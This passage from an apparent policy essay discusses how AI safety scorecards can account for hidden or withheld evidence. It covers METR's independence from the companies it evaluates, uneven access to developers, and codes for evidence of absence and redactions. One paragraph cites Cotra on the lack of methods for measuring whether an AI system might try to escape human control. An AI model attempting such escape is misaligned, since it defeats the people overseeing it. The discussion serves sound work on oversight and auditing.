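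The time needed is a bigger obstacle to covering the whole industry. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed took roughly 28 person-weeks, on Bot Mutiny's figures. The same work at all nine companies in the AI Safety Index would take about 250 person-weeks, nearly five years of one person's time, to answer one question. Most indicators of safety practice are simpler to check, and sampling would cut the number of checks by three-quarters in the example above. An assessor could also check a few companies each year, as long as it chose them at random and they did not know when they would be checked.

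Critics also doubt that evaluators can stay independent of the companies that let them in. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the independence rules for accountants.

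METR has a policy of taking no payment for risk assessments, and it has published critical reviews. These are good reasons to trust its honesty, but they don't address the point about authority. METR wrote that the need for good working relationships had affected which redactions it challenged in its four-company pilot. A legal right of access would remove some of that pressure. So would rules on disclosing financial ties and rules on moving between companies and auditors, and Brundage and colleagues recommend both kinds of rules.

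A different problem, Cotra argues, is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. The term "auditing" may therefore overstate what evaluators can do. This is a strong objection to giving a company a single grade for how well it controls its models, but a much weaker one to asking plain questions of fact, such as whether the company ran a test before release or how many people can copy its weights. A sample of hidden indicators would be most reliable if it started with questions like these.

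Access is also uneven. METR lists 15 reports on the capabilities of particular models since 2023. It produced 12 in partnership with developers, all on models from Anthropic or OpenAI. The other three cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, and their developers were not involved. A scorecard that mixed private evidence on some companies with public evidence on others would no longer measure them all in the same way, and could penalise the companies that had opened their records.

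An assessor could avoid this by basing the main score on evidence available for every company and using private evidence only to narrow the range around it. If hidden indicators deserve 20% of the weight, Anthropic's published score of 2.66 gives a worst-case range of 2.13 to 2.99. If five random checks averaged 2.0, the estimate would be 2.53, with a 95% interval of about 2.38 to 2.68. The bottom of Anthropic's range would rise by 0.25, even though the checks found hidden work that was worse than the visible work.

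Readers who judged companies by the bottom of their ranges would therefore reward most of those that showed assessors more. In this example, a company would gain unless its hidden indicators averaged below about 0.76, roughly a D-. Refusing to show more would then be stronger evidence of weak hidden work than silence is now, though still not proof.

### What a scorecard could publish now

Assessors can show more of what their scorecards leave out without new access to companies. They could start by listing every indicator they considered and dropped, with the reason. "No comparable evidence", "no difference between companies" and "outside our scope" have different implications. Readers of the 2024 AI Safety Index could have learned from such a list what happened to the survey's questions about cybersecurity. An auditor could also draw a sample from the list of dropped indicators.

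The grid of evidence should mark evidence of absence apart from no evidence, and a survey can help if it allows a plain "no". In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked whether companies had commissioned outside tests before release, and one of the possible answers was that they had commissioned none. OpenAI answered yes and named several testers. A company that ticked "no" would have given evidence of absence, while one that skipped the question would have left a blank. Five codes would cover most cases:

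| Code | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of practice | A document, test or witness supports it | OpenAI's named outside testers in 2025 |
| Evidence of absence | The company admits the gap, or someone else has shown it | Z.ai's statement that it commissioned no independent tests for dangerous capabilities |
| No evidence | The assessor looked and found nothing either way | DeepSeek's testing for biological and chemical risks |
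| Withheld | The evidence exists, but the company refused or redacted it | The internal data behind METR's study of research speed |
| Not applicable | The practice makes no sense for this company | Marking AI-generated images at a company that makes none |

Each overall grade should come with a range and the share of the grade that is based on no evidence. If the security of model weights counted as a seventh domain, Anthropic's C+ would become "C to B-, with one-seventh of the grade based on no evidence". Some readers will want to weight security differently, so the assessor could publish a spreadsheet that lets them.

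Assessors who rely on redacted documents should say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. METR (2026) did this in its March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. It counted five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. It noted that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and it suggested a more accurate label for the public safety redaction. METR judged that publishing the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. A scorecard could attach a similar note to each grade, with the number of redactions, the company's reasons, and whether the grade would have been different without the redacted passages.
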